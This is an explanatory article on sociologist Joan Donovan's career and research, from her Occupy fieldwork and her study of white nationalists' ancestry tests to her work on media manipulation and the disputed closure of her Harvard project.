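# Joan Donovan: her career and research, from UC San Diego and UCLA to Harvard and Boston University

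## Education and first research, from the Occupy movement to Data & Society

Joan Donovan is an American sociologist who studies how people use the internet to organise, manipulate news coverage and spread disinformation. She has taught at Boston University since 2023. Before that she directed a research project on media manipulation at Harvard, which ended in a public dispute over why it closed.

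Donovan's field distinguishes between terms that people tend to blur in everyday speech. Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. Disinformation is false information spread with the intent to deceive. Media manipulation is the deliberate use of the features of news media and online platforms to win attention for a claim or cause, often by hiding its source. A true story pushed by a hundred fake accounts would also count, because manipulation doesn't require lying about the subject itself.

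Her posts, from the start of her doctorate, are these:

- 2008 to 2015: doctoral student at the University of California San Diego (PhD in sociology and science studies, 2015)
- 2015 to 2017: postdoctoral fellow at the Institute for Society and Genetics, University of California Los Angeles (UCLA)
- 2016 or 2017 to 2018: research lead on media manipulation at Data & Society, a research institute in New York
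- 2018 to 2023: Harvard Kennedy School, where she directed the Technology and Social Change project
- since 2023: assistant professor at Boston University

Donovan earned her doctorate at UC San Diego and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at UCLA, a fixed-term research post for someone who already has a PhD, according to both her Boston University staff profile, *Joan Donovan*, and the CV she wrote while at Harvard. Some accounts list UCLA as part of her education, but she took no degree there. The CV also shows that she studied liberal arts at Northeastern University for two years in the late 1990s, then business at the University of Massachusetts, before earning a BA and an MA in sociology at Concordia University in Montreal. Her master's thesis was on stigma and American psychiatry.

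### Inside the Occupy movement

On 17 September 2011, demonstrators protesting against the power of the banks set up camp in Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street in Manhattan. They stayed until 15 November, and within a month of the first night people had started occupations in more than a thousand other places. Occupy was a networked social movement, meaning a protest movement without central leadership that coordinates largely through communication technology. Much of the early research on it dealt with its use of social media. In her doctoral dissertation, *Technologies of Social Change*, Donovan (2015) argued that social media let people find one another but do not give them the means to organise for long, which requires infrastructure that somebody has to build.

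She opens with two protest camps set up seven blocks apart in New York on 14 June 2011. Activists drawn largely from Anonymous, a loose network of online protesters, had called for an occupation of Zuccotti Park until Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, stepped down. Their video appeals had drawn hundreds of thousands of views, but sixteen people came, four of them ready to camp, and the organisers gave up the park. Students and professors of the City University of New York led the other camp, Bloombergville, outside City Hall in protest against Mayor Michael Bloomberg's budget cuts. They had done little on social media but had recruited a good deal in person, and their turnout was fair and steady. The protest culminated two weeks later in thirteen arrests, after several members barricaded a building where the city was about to vote on the budget.

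The two camps differed in too many ways to give a clean comparison of online publicity and in-person organizing, and Donovan lists several of the differences. The video calling on people to occupy had gone out only three days before, and the coordinating website opened on the day itself. Viewers lived all over the country, and there was no way to know how many could get to New York. Americans were used to marches that lasted a few hours, but this call asked them to live in a park until the central bank gave in. The demands, which included using racketeering law against financiers, may not have meant much to the public. Bloombergville, by contrast, had a local grievance and a vote to stop. Neither camp got what it wanted. The episode does support the narrower point that view counts are a poor predictor of who will turn up.

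What happened next matters more to her argument. One of the disappointed protesters, Gary Roland, walked over to Bloombergville that evening, and the two groups began to plan a second occupation of Wall Street through a Google Group, Facebook, blogs and in-person meetings. In Donovan's reading, the groups had complementary skills, since the Bloombergville protesters knew how to keep a camp going and the Anonymous network knew how to broadcast one. She gives social media a lot of credit for what followed in September, when a video collective streamed from Zuccotti Park almost around the clock. Footage of a police officer pepper-spraying women already penned behind a barricade spread online for days before the large news organisations covered it.

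Donovan joined the Los Angeles camp as a protester on 1 October 2011, expecting to be there briefly. A week later she helped set up the San Diego camp, saw 500 people at its assembly, and decided that this was her research project. She thought the camps would not last, so she needed to study something that might. Her subject came out of the camps' failure to keep up with their email; one of the movement's main websites had 10,000 unread messages. On 24 October a New York committee held a conference call for all the camps. Donovan and a few others dialled in from Los Angeles on a speakerphone and found at least eighty other places on the line. She joined the small team that planned the calls, which grew into InterOccupy, a conference-call and web platform for the whole movement.

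In 2010 Donovan had spent four months observing data managers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, who learned how each scientist preferred to communicate before asking for any data. She took that habit to the camps. InterOccupy had almost no money (its one notable grant was $5,000, in March 2012), so it combined existing tools: a commercial conferencing service, shared Google documents, Facebook, Twitter and an email list that reached 33,000 people. After eleven of the planners met for three days in a Manhattan apartment in December 2011, the number of calls rose from between one and five a week to nearly twenty.

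Much of the work went into making rules. A rival group was also holding calls between camps, and the planners spent at least twelve hours discussing their relationship to other groups and who had the right to speak. Occupy Wall Street eventually asked each camp to form a committee to communicate with the others. Some anarchists refused to use the telephone because calls can be recorded. InterOccupy recorded its calls anyway, at first so that people who had missed one could listen, and later so that there would be a full record if a prosecutor ever used a call as evidence. Donovan uses "infrastructure" to mean details like these, most of which would not appear in a list of the apps Occupy used. She takes the idea from Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, who describe infrastructure as something that connects people, technologies and ideas and goes unnoticed until it breaks.

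Her committee shaped her approach. The sociologist Martha Lampland chaired it and encouraged her to do the fieldwork. Manuel Castells, known for his theory of the "network society", contributed the idea of communication power, roughly the power to define a situation on one's own terms. The other members were Kelly Gates, Isaac Martin, Charles Thorpe and Geoffrey Bowker, a leading scholar of information infrastructure.

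Donovan called her method militant ethnography, in which the researcher works for the movement she is studying and tries to produce knowledge it can use. She took part in hundreds of calls, held about eighty-three short interviews in the camps and longer ones with twenty-three people who had built infrastructure for movements like Occupy, and gave drafts to InterOccupy's volunteers for comment. She could therefore follow the arguments behind the public posts, which nobody can recover from a download of tweets. She was also assessing a platform she had helped to build, and asking its other builders to check her account.

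Donovan's best evidence is what happened after Hurricane Sandy struck New York at the end of October 2012. The police had cleared the Occupy camps long before, and that summer many in InterOccupy had thought things were over. Four of its New York members put up a web page listing where to find food, heat and medicine. They wrote to old lists of Occupy medics and organisers, churches lent their kitchens, and the page grew into a relief effort called Occupy Sandy. Donovan, who answered its email, says it mobilised 50,000 volunteers and raised $1.9 million. She concludes that a year of running calls and lists had been practice for the relief effort, and that people who had written Occupy off had been looking in the wrong place. The sequence of events fits her conclusion, but it is a single case, and a hurricane creates need and goodwill that a political campaign cannot count on. Donovan grants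 that the conditions of the crisis matter a great deal.

Donovan had already published a chapter with the media theorist Tiziana Terranova, in 2013, on the paradoxes of using corporate social media in such movements. Her dissertation describes many small ways that protesters worked around the problem. Members of Occupy Los Angeles could not alter Facebook's software, so they changed their middle names on the site to "OccupyLosAngeles" so that its search, which looked first at people's names, would find them. Donovan would soon be studying a very different group of people who had learned to do much the same with genetic databases.

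### White nationalists and their DNA tests

The next project began in September 2015, when UCLA's Participation Lab started studying how white supremacists use genetic ancestry tests, according to Donovan, Christopher Kelty and colleagues in *Understanding Trump's 100-Day Plan through a White Supremacist Worldview*. Donovan managed a group of nine faculty members and students there, under Kelty and the sociologist Aaron Panofsky. Testing companies compare a customer's DNA with that of reference groups of presumed origin and report the similarity as percentages. A white nationalist who takes a test risks learning that he isn't white by his own standard.

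Panofsky and Donovan studied Stormfront, a forum that former Ku Klux Klan leader Don Black launched in the mid-1990s and that admits only people of white, non-Jewish descent. Scientific American's *White Nationalists Are Flocking to Genetic Ancestry Tests* (August 2017) reports that a team searched some 12 million posts for terms such as "DNA test", "haplotype" and "23andMe", and that the researchers then read the results. Their final sample was 70 discussion threads containing just over 3,000 posts, written between 2004 and 2016. Donovan estimated that in 2016 she spent about four hours a day reading the forum.

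The core of the analysis is a set of 153 posts in which users gave their results. Kampourakis and Fux (2025), in *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, a review of research on such tests, set out how these divide:

| What the post showed | Posts |
|---|---|
| Results reported, with no sign of what the user had hoped for | 51 |
| Hopes confirmed: the user already knew | 28 |
| Hopes confirmed: a welcome surprise | 25 |
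| Hopes challenged: an unwelcome surprise | 28 |
| Hopes challenged: unsure how to read the result | 21 |

Accounts of the total differ. Kampourakis and Fux count 639 posts that revealed results and say the researchers could identify the testing technology in 153 of them, while press reports from 2017 give 153 as the total. In either case, the breakdown covers only the 153, and it corrects an impression that some of the coverage left. About a third of these users had clearly good news, a third had bad or puzzling news, and the rest gave no sign of having hoped for anything.

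The researchers were interested in how the forum answered people with bad news. They sorted the replies with what Paul, in *UCLA Study*, the university's own report, calls a decision tree. It first separated good news from bad, then divided the replies to bad news by whether they rejected the test or reinterpreted it. Those who rejected it trusted their family records, recommended a "mirror test" (if you look white, you are), or claimed that Jewish owners of the companies were sowing doubt among whites. Other members pointed out that this last claim was wrong. Explaining the result away was much more common. Akpan (2017), in *How white supremacists respond when their DNA says they're not 'white'*, counted 2,341 posts in the discussions that followed the 153 announcements, and 1,260 of them offered an educational or scientific explanation. A typical explanation was that 5 per cent of non-European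 ancestry was statistical error. Others questioned how the company had picked its reference groups.

Geneticists and anthropologists also make the second kind of objection, and Panofsky warned against dismissing the white nationalists who made it as ignorant. They had learned a fair amount of genetics and were using it to protect a belief they already held. He concluded that nobody should rely on genetic information to change a white nationalist's mind.

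In *Cracking Open the Black Box of Genetic Ancestry Testing*, a companion paper on the same threads, Donovan, Pasquetto and Pierre coded the posts for talk about what results meant, how people managed their reputation after disclosing them, and what they knew about the companies and their databases. Some users uploaded their raw data to third-party sites such as GEDmatch, which recalculate ancestry against different reference samples, and reported "whiter" results. In more than a hundred posts on the subject, the researchers found no site that everyone trusted. They could not check whether the sites gave whiter results, because they had neither the users' data nor the sites' methods.

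Forum members were not always sympathetic. When one man announced that he was 61 per cent European and proud of it, a member told him to drink cyanide. Members also abused a poster who considered Germans superior to other Europeans, and dismissed him as a troll. Donovan and colleagues conclude that members were defending a line between too narrow and too broad an idea of whiteness, but could not say where that line was. Panofsky told Scientific American that newcomers were more likely than trusted members to be excluded over a test result. Kampourakis and Fux add that users who seemed humble got more help than defensive ones.

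Forum posts are limited evidence of what people believe. The study could hardly have found anyone who got an unwelcome result and quietly left the movement, because they would not have posted about it. The researchers could not confirm who the users were or whether they had reported their results truthfully. What users wrote in front of other white nationalists may also have differed from what they thought. Panofsky's practical conclusion, though sensible, therefore goes a little further than the data support. An experiment can better measure a change of mind. Kampourakis and Fux describe one in which Wendy Roth and colleagues gave ancestry tests to a random half of 802 white Americans. On average, the tests did not change how strongly people believed that race is genetic, but the belief weakened among those who knew a lot about genetics and grew among the few who knew very little. However,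 the participants were members of the general public, and it would be hard to recruit Stormfront users for a similar trial.

Panofsky and Donovan published the full study in *Social Studies of Science* in 2019. It won the David Edge Prize in 2020. The Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) praised its account of how users held on to their whiteness in the face of bad news in the prize announcement, *Edge Prize 2020*.

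### Data & Society and the question of attention

The two sociologists had first presented the work in Montreal in August 2017, about 48 hours after a violent white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. By then Donovan had moved to Data & Society, though exactly when she started is unclear. Her CV lists her as research lead there from 2016 to 2018, which overlaps with her UCLA fellowship. The institute's page on her, *Joan Donovan*, lists her as project lead from 2017 to 2018.

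Donovan ran the Media Manipulation Initiative, which, according to her Boston University profile, mapped how interest groups, governments, political operatives, corporations and others use the internet and the media to disrupt social institutions. She supervised a team of fourteen postdocs, researchers, visiting faculty and fellows, and her CV lists three 2018 reports that she co-wrote. *Dead Reckoning*, with Robyn Caplan and Lauren Hanson, dealt with content moderation after the alarm over "fake news". She wrote *Algorithmic Accountability* with Caplan, Hanson and Jeanna Matthews, and *Weaponizing the Digital Influence Machine* with Anthony Nadler and Matthew Crain. Her earlier studies had followed the people who use a technology, but in this job she also had to consider the companies that run it, and her CV lists corporate accountability as part of the agenda she drew up.

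On 1 June 2018, Donovan and danah boyd, the technology scholar who founded Data & Society, published "The case for quarantining extremist ideas" in *The Guardian*. They argued that news editors should limit the attention they give to extremists. Their concern follows from the definition of media manipulation. If a group stages an event to get into the news, a reporter who covers it helps the group, however hostile the report.

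The obvious objection is that this lets a few gatekeepers decide what the public may hear. Readers have an interest in knowing that a violent movement exists, and an editor who is used to leaving things out may leave out the wrong ones. Donovan and boyd could reply that editors cannot avoid choosing. No newspaper prints everything, and running a profile of an extremist on the front page is as much a decision as running a paragraph on page twelve. That seems right, but it doesn't help editors judge which events the public needs to know about, or give readers a way to find out what they have missed.

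Donovan's own fieldwork also suggests a practical difficulty, which is that an editor's silence has much less effect once a story is spreading without the editor's help. In her account of the pepper-spray footage from 2011, the large news organisations covered the story late, and did so because so many people were already discussing it online that they would have lost their credibility by ignoring it. She presented this as a success for protesters who had no access to the press, but extremists can use the same route.

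## The Harvard project on media manipulation, 2018 to 2023

Donovan moved to the Harvard Kennedy School in December 2018 to direct the Technology and Social Change project, or TaSC, which studied how groups use communication technology to bring about social change, good or bad. The team was part of the Shorenstein Center, the school's research centre on media, politics and public policy. Donovan became the centre's research director in 2020, and she taught courses on media manipulation as an adjunct lecturer. She was on staff and never held a tenure-track post at Harvard. The university closed the project in 2023.

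The team mixed academics and journalists. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *About Us* page lists Brian Friedberg, an ethnographer of online communities, and Robert Faris, who studies media ecosystems with computational methods, alongside Emily Dreyfuss, a former senior editor at WIRED, and Jane Lytvynenko, who had reported on disinformation for BuzzFeed News. The funders included Craig Newmark's philanthropy and the Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations. In *The True Costs of Misinformation*, a talk at Harvard, Donovan (2020) said of technology companies, "We'll take meetings with anybody, we just won't take their money or data." This rule protected her independence, but without the companies' data her team often could not see how many people had read the posts it studied.

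Donovan and Friedberg called their method investigative digital ethnography. They followed manipulators and white supremacists online for years, sometimes watching several hundred hours of video for one report, and used journalists' techniques to document who had planned what. In a webinar transcribed in the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Criticism Inside, Alternatives Alongside* (2020), Donovan explained that such planning is often visible because pushing a topic onto a platform's trending list takes many people, so the organisers have to recruit in the open. When a topic trends and nobody can find signs of recruitment, she suspects that a few people arranged it in a boardroom. The method therefore works better on amateurs than on professionals, who may be more dangerous.

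### Hiding the source

Reporters would rarely take a story from an anonymous extremist, so the extremist needs to hide where it came from. *Source Hacking* (Donovan and Friedberg, 2019), a report for Data & Society, describes four techniques for doing this, with American cases from 2016 to 2018.

Viral sloganeering means packing a divisive message into a short phrase that can spread without its authors. In October 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a plan to put up plain flyers reading "It's okay to be white" on college campuses. Participants were instructed not to advertise any white supremacist group. People who saw the flyers called them racist, colleges responded, and student and local papers, then national outlets, covered the dispute. The Washington Post and The Boston Globe named 4chan as the source. A Fox News commentator presented the story as liberal outrage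 and never mentioned 4chan, which was the coverage the organisers had hoped for.

In leak forgery, someone releases a fake document as if it had leaked. In December 2017, Omar Navarro, a Republican running against Congresswoman Maxine Waters, tweeted a forged letter in which she appeared to ask a bank for a donation in exchange for letting 41,000 immigrants move to her district. It got little attention until Waters publicly asked Twitter to remove it and the Los Angeles Times covered her call for an investigation. A web address at the bottom of the image led back to 8chan, another anonymous board.

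An evidence collage is an image that combines screenshots and text, some true and some false, to look like the result of an investigation. After a white supremacist drove his car into counter-protesters in Charlottesville in August 2017, 4chan users looked up the number plate, found a previous owner and made collages accusing his son, whom they presented as a disgruntled leftist. Several right-wing sites ran the story, and the family had to hide for days. One collage looked like the work of many people, but Donovan and Friedberg noticed that two of its screenshots had come from the same phone, because they showed the same battery level, time and open apps.

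Keyword squatting means taking over the names and search terms that people will use to look something up. In 2017, opponents of Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement with no official accounts, set up fake ones. Kevin Stafford, who made parody videos as "Boston Antifa", appeared on Fox News posing as a member and claimed that police horses could be racist Trump supporters. Fox left a clip of the interview on Twitter after he admitted the hoax.

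The report is most useful on small clues like these, which a reporter can check in minutes. Its categories are less reliable. Donovan and Friedberg defined viral sloganeering as the repackaging of "reactionary talking points", which meant only one political side could do it. A year later the team widened the definition to include revolutionary talking points, which is fairer but makes manipulation harder to distinguish from ordinary campaigning. Another of their cases is "Jobs Not Mobs", a 2018 slogan that Reddit users refined and President Trump then tweeted. Bots helped spread it, but many of the people who shared it seem simply to have liked it.

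### The life cycle of a campaign

In the autumn of 2020 TaSC launched the Media Manipulation Casebook, an online collection of case studies that follow campaigns from start to finish. By December it held about fourteen. The cases range from pranksters and extremists posing as Black activists on Twitter to a leak of photographs of an executed Egyptian militant, apparently timed to match the plot of a television drama that Egypt's security services had paid for. The Casebook's *Code Book* (2020) sets out the team's rules. They chose cases for novelty, scale and good evidence, and at least two people coded each one, with a third if they disagreed. The team did not treat manipulation as bad in itself, since activists under censorship may have no other way to be heard.

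Every case follows the same five stages. On 6 November 2020, three days after the presidential election, Donovan used them in the Wenner-Gren Foundation webinar to describe the "Stop the Steal" campaign, which was still going on.

Stage one covers planning and origins. Trump's campaign consultant Roger Stone coined the phrase "Stop the Steal" during the 2016 Republican primaries and revived it for that year's general election, Harvard Magazine reported in June 2021. Republicans used it again during a Florida recount in 2018, according to Hot Air's *Stop the Steal's massive disinformation campaign connected to Roger Stone* (2020). Before the 2020 election, Trump told his supporters that only massive fraud could explain a loss.

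In stage two, the organisers seed the campaign across platforms. A loose coalition of right-wing operatives ran a Facebook group called "Stop the Steal", which opened on 4 November. Well-known conspiracy theorists promoted it, and Facebook's software recommended it to likely supporters. Harvard Magazine reports that the group had more than 300,000 members after 24 hours, while Donovan said nearly 400,000.

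In stage three, journalists, politicians, activists and companies respond. Reporters wrote about the hashtag, mostly to say that it was full of misinformation. The movement also spread to the streets, and the broadcaster Alex Jones and the activist Ali Alexander went to state capitols to press officials not to certify the result. Donovan considers this the decisive stage, because most campaigns fail when nobody newsworthy responds.

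Stage four is mitigation, or attempts to limit the damage. Facebook shut the group down on 5 November, after some calls to violence, and removed a series of event pages. In stage five the manipulators adapt. On the day of the shutdown Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, opened his own "Stop the Steal" group, which he renamed "Own Your Vote" a day later, and Facebook left it up. Slashdot's *Facebook Can't Seem To Do Anything About 'Stop the Steal' Groups* (2020), citing a VICE News story, reported that copycat groups followed. Donovan had said in the webinar that her team would watch for adaptations. On the morning of 6 January 2021, hours before the crowd broke into the Capitol, she tweeted that the day would bring "the full break of the MAGA movement from representative politics".

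The model gives people in different jobs a common way to describe a campaign and consider whether to act yet. In *The Lifecycle of Media Manipulation*, a 2020 chapter for journalists, Donovan advises them to start from whichever stage they come across and trace the campaign backward and forward. The stages can overlap, since a critical news article can count as a response or as mitigation. The Casebook cannot be used to test her claim that most campaigns fail for lack of attention, because the team looked for cases with wide coverage or high engagement. In the code book, the team warns readers not to draw statistics from the collection. "Stop the Steal" shows a limit of the advice that Donovan and boyd gave editors in 2018, because editors who can ignore a flyer can hardly ignore a president who says that an election was stolen.

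In *Viral Slogan*, Leaver and Donovan (2021) traced the false claim that a secret supercomputer called Hammer and a program called Scorecard had switched votes to Joe Biden. It spread from a self-published blog to Bannon's show and then to Fox. The Washington Post, Reuters, other outlets and the federal agency for election security debunked it in November, but it kept circulating. On 21 December, Fox and Newsmax aired segments walking back their earlier claims, apparently because two voting-machine companies had sent them legal threats. Sidney Powell, the lawyer who had done much to spread the story, retracted nothing. In this case, at least, legal threats seem to have influenced broadcasters more than fact-checking did.

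### What the Capitol defendants said

In *President Trump Is Calling Us to Fight* (2022), Donovan, Fagan and Lee examined the reasons people gave for joining the attack. They read 469 federal court documents on 417 defendants. Most of the documents set out the government's case at the time of arrest, quoting posts, private messages and interviews. Another 51 were sentencing memoranda, which the researchers included to show some of the defence's side. They started with seventeen categories of motive, added, merged and dropped some as they read, and ended with fifteen. One defendant could have several motives.

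| Motive | Defendants | Share of 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Trump | 86 | 20.6% |
| Belief that the 2020 election was rigged | 86 | 20.6% |
| Revolution, civil war or secession | 33 | 7.9% |
| Being part of history | 31 | 7.4% |
| Peaceful protest | 29 | 7.0% |
| General interest in violence | 26 | 6.2% |
| Protecting or "taking back" the country | 24 | 5.8% |
| Distrust of government | 24 | 5.8% |
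| Opposition to Marxism, socialism or communism | 24 | 5.8% |
| QAnon, a conspiracy theory about satanic paedophiles | 17 | 4.1% |
| Resisting tyranny | 12 | 2.9% |
| Religion | 10 | 2.4% |
| Coronavirus restrictions or vaccines | 9 | 2.2% |
| Free speech | 5 | 1.2% |
| Curiosity | 2 | 0.5% |

The study found support for Trump among the motives of about one defendant in five, and its coders did not rank motives. WBUR (2022), a Boston radio station, was therefore wrong to report that the study had confirmed that Trump was the main motive of most of the attackers. However, one in five probably understates the share among defendants who gave any reason. The fifteen motive counts add up to 418, and several defendants appear under more than one heading, so some of the 417 defendants must have no recorded motive.

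The Trump category is also loose. It includes a man whose Facebook photo showed him in a "Make America Great Again" cap, which is evidence of whom he supported but not of why he went to Washington. The 35 instances in which defendants said they were following Trump's orders are stronger evidence. One defendant, Kelly Meggs, wrote two weeks before the attack, "He called us all to the Capitol and wants us to make it wild."

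Court papers have limits as evidence of motive. FBI agents record what helps to prove a charge, and Donovan and colleagues suspect that this is why QAnon, so visible in photographs of the riot, rarely appears in the documents. Defence lawyers have reason to say that their clients came in peace or that Trump was to blame. The people who went inside may also have been more committed than those who stayed out. The researchers present their figures as trends within the documents and do not generalise to the crowd. Their breakdown of the documents by type does not add up to 469. They hoped that someone would repeat the work with testimony given under oath. CREW's *Trump has called all patriots*, a later count by an advocacy group, found 210 defendants who said they were answering Trump's calls, but the group was looking for such statements, and its total doesn't show what share of all defendants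 made them.

Donovan and colleagues also argue that a fear of losing status ran through nearly all the documents. They draw on the sociologist Rory McVeigh, who holds that relatively privileged groups mobilise when they think others are about to gain power at their expense. Some of the quotations fit, especially those about taking the country back. But the researchers describe the fear as largely unstated, so this part of the study rests more on their interpretation than on their counts.

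Donovan and her coauthors use the term "networked incitement" for what they think happened at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Leaders use several platforms at once to summon a movement and direct it while it is acting, whereas in ordinary incitement a speaker urges a crowd to act. Their example is Trump, who called supporters to Washington in his posts and later told them on Twitter to go home. Donovan's dissertation described the opposite case, in which people without a leader built their own means of coordination.

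The study supports the claim that Trump summoned the crowd much better than the claim that he directed it. It recorded why people came but mostly did not trace how instructions reached them during the riot. There is some evidence that the crowd was following events, since one defendant said that people "went crazy" on learning that Vice President Mike Pence had "turned on us". But Donovan had told Harvard Magazine a year earlier that the country was lucky the mob was not networked in a way that let "a single entity" order it to raise its guns. Her description sounds like a crowd that Trump could call together but only partly control.

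### *Meme Wars* and the case for regulation

Donovan, Dreyfuss and Friedberg put these episodes into a longer history in their book *Meme Wars* (2022), which runs from Occupy to the attack on the Capitol. A meme is an image or phrase that people copy and alter as they pass it on. They argue that far-right groups used memes to recruit members, carry fringe ideas into mainstream politics and eventually bring people onto the streets. Memes suit this purpose because they are easy to share, and people who post them can tell anyone who objects that it was a joke. A history like this can show how the ideas travelled, but it is harder to show from it how far American politics would have gone the same way without the memes.

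Before the book came out, Donovan testified about online deception to a House subcommittee in January 2020 and about algorithms and amplification to a Senate subcommittee in April 2021. Between those hearings she also appeared before the House Intelligence Committee, and she went over what she had presented there in her December 2020 talk. She compared misinformation to second-hand smoke, arguing that advertisers pay for social media while the cost of dealing with misinformation falls on other people, such as doctors with frightened patients and election officials who have no budget for answering rumours.

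In the same talk she proposed four remedies:

- Platforms should have an open plan for selecting and moderating content, with 10,000 librarians to help them separate accurate information from opinion.
- They should distribute reliable news in a way that supports public media.
- Posts or accounts that regularly reach a large audience should face rules like those for broadcasters. She mentioned 50,000 people as an example.
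- Technology companies should pay for independent civil rights audits and give the auditors the data they need, including records of what the companies removed or promoted.

The audits look the most practical, since they would produce evidence without anyone having to rule on what is true. The broadcasting rule would leave most private conversation alone, but somebody would have to decide what counts as misinformation once a post fell under it. American politicians who distrust the platforms with that power are unlikely to trust a regulator with it. Donovan said some members of Congress had already told her they wanted no moderation at all.

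### How much does disinformation matter?

All of this work is based on the assumption that online disinformation does serious political harm, but some of Donovan's colleagues at Harvard doubted that it was a main cause of that harm. The law professor Yochai Benkler and his collaborators examined the most discussed stories about election fraud in 2020 and looked for what had set off each surge of coverage. Benkler told Harvard Magazine that in the vast majority of cases the trigger was Trump or a story in the mass media, and that social media followed within hours or a day. He traces the market for such claims to the 1980s, when televangelism became a big business. The radio host Rush Limbaugh then showed how profitable outrage could be, and Fox News followed in the 1990s. Matthew Baum, a professor at the Kennedy School, thinks that social media worsen polarisation but did not create it, and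 blames older causes such as gerrymandering and economic alienation.

Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues made a broader version of the objection in a 2024 *Nature* review, "Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation". They concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe strongly motivated to look for it. They also found that commentators exaggerate the role of algorithms and the extent to which social media causes polarisation.

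Donovan replied to Benkler that no study can isolate people who only watched Fox or listened to the radio and had no contact with social media. She is right, but if nobody can separate the two influences, nobody can say that the attack on the Capitol was "an outcome, of the design of Facebook", as she told the same magazine. Her own evidence often fits Benkler's account. A Trump consultant coined "Stop the Steal", and the defendants who thought the election was rigged often said they had heard it from Trump.

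A better reply from her work is that averages are the wrong measure for this kind of harm. The 417 defendants were a tiny fraction of the people who heard that the election was stolen, and a national survey could easily have missed them. Budak and colleagues accept much of this, and want platforms to answer for what happens among the people who consume the most false content. Donovan never claimed that every online lie matters. In the Wenner-Gren Foundation webinar, she said that lies become important when they scale and "when people in power take it up". On that view, Benkler's elites enter at stage three of her model, although in 2020 they were involved from stage one.

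This reply justifies studying small groups closely, but it does not show that the platforms made those groups larger or more dangerous. A team that took no data from the companies would have had difficulty finding out whether they did.

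## Why the Harvard project ended: the competing accounts

Donovan's team took no data from technology companies, but in the autumn of 2021 she obtained a large set of Facebook's internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed to federal regulators and Congress. Donovan called the documents, known as the Facebook Files, the most important in internet history and wanted to put them online in a searchable archive. Less than two years later her project at Harvard had ended, and she and the university disagree about whether the documents were part of the reason.

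The main dates are these:

- **29 October 2021:** Donovan spoke about the Facebook Files to the Dean's Council, a group that gives the Kennedy School money and advice.
- **7 December 2021:** The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for an AI institute.
- **24 August 2022:** Douglas Elmendorf, the school's dean, told Donovan that TaSC would have to close by the summer of 2024.
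- **2 February 2023:** The Harvard Crimson (2023), the student newspaper, reported that he was forcing her out. More than a hundred Harvard affiliates called for his resignation.
- **31 August 2023:** Her job and the project ended, and she moved to Boston University.
- **28 November 2023:** Her lawyers sent Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023) to Harvard and to state and federal officials. Whistleblower Aid is a non-profit legal group that had also worked with Haugen.
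- **June 2024:** The Chronicle of Higher Education published "The Distortions of Joan Donovan", an investigation by Stephanie M. Lee.

### What each side says

In the disclosure, Donovan alleges that the Kennedy School's leaders tried to diminish or destroy her team's work to protect donors with ties to Meta, Facebook's parent company. She says the school's treatment of her work changed with the Dean's Council meeting. Elliot Schrage, a council member and former head of communications and public policy at Facebook, objected angrily to her talk, she says. Ten days later Elmendorf emailed her with questions about her research. She says that from January 2022 the school kept her project short of staff and its grant paperwork stalled. At the August meeting, by her account, Elmendorf barred her from starting projects, raising money or hiring anyone except to replace people who left.

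She also says he told her she had no academic freedom because she was staff. Elmendorf defended the principle in an interview quoted in *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (Montgomery, 2023). He said academic freedom includes the final decisions about which projects to pursue, what money to seek and when to publish, and that the school leaves those decisions to its faculty.

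In its *Statement by HKS on recent news concerning allegations against the Kennedy School*, the Harvard Kennedy School called Donovan's allegations of unfair treatment and donor interference false. It said that all its research projects need a faculty leader and that it had hired Donovan as a staff member to manage one of them. It said that when the project's original faculty leader left Harvard, it tried for some time to find another, failed, and gave the project more than a year to wind down. The school also said that it had not fired Donovan, that most of her team had stayed on in new roles, and that donors have no influence over its research.

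The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative told the Washington Post that it had "no involvement in Dr. Donovan's departure", according to *Joan Donovan speaks out about Meta and her ouster from Harvard* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review. Latanya Sweeney, the Kennedy School professor who worked with Donovan on the archive, told the Crimson that the disclosure contained many "inaccuracies and falsehoods". She said she had been in charge of the archive from the start and that Meta had no influence over it or any of her other work.

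Another possibility is that Elmendorf thought Donovan had become too prominent. Two staff members told the Crimson that she had heard this was the reason. In an email to Donovan on 6 January 2023, Elmendorf mentioned "my earlier decision about not raising the profile of your projects", according to the news site Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* (2023). Harvard officials told Semafor that her profile, her stance on Facebook and the political rows around her had played no part.

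The email carries weight because the dean wrote it himself. But he wrote it more than four months after telling Donovan the project would close, and a dean who is winding down a project might well not want to promote it. Donovan's own account supports this explanation more directly. She says Elmendorf told her in August 2022 that he could have ignored a smaller team, and that Nancy Gibbs, the director of the Shorenstein Center, had angrily accused her that summer of having "raised a center in the middle of Shorenstein". Donovan had a staff of more than twenty and says she had raised $12 million. A dean might have worried about a staff member running a project that large, regardless of which company she criticised.

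### The faculty rule

Both sides agree that the rule had exceptions. Gibbs wrote in an email to the centre's affiliates, quoted in Semafor's *Harvard is shutting down a disinformation research hub*, that there could be "limited exceptions" but that they could not continue indefinitely. The dean could also explicitly designate someone outside the faculty to lead a project. Gibbs said the closure was "solely driven by that policy". Donovan says nobody told her about the requirement when she was hired, and that Harvard signed grant agreements naming her as director. One agreement, for $830,000, allowed the funder to stop paying if she left and the school could not find a satisfactory replacement.

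The project also had faculty sponsors, at least formally. Gibbs became one in 2019, but a Harvard official told Semafor that she was "not really leading that project intellectually". The Crimson reported that Sweeney became co-principal investigator in mid-September 2022, about three weeks after Elmendorf told Donovan that TaSC would close. Donovan says Sweeney already held that role in August. The school apparently wanted a professor to direct the research, not only sponsor it formally. That standard is reasonable, but someone has to judge whether a project meets it, so the rule better explains how Elmendorf could close TaSC than why he did so in 2022, after letting it run for more than three years.

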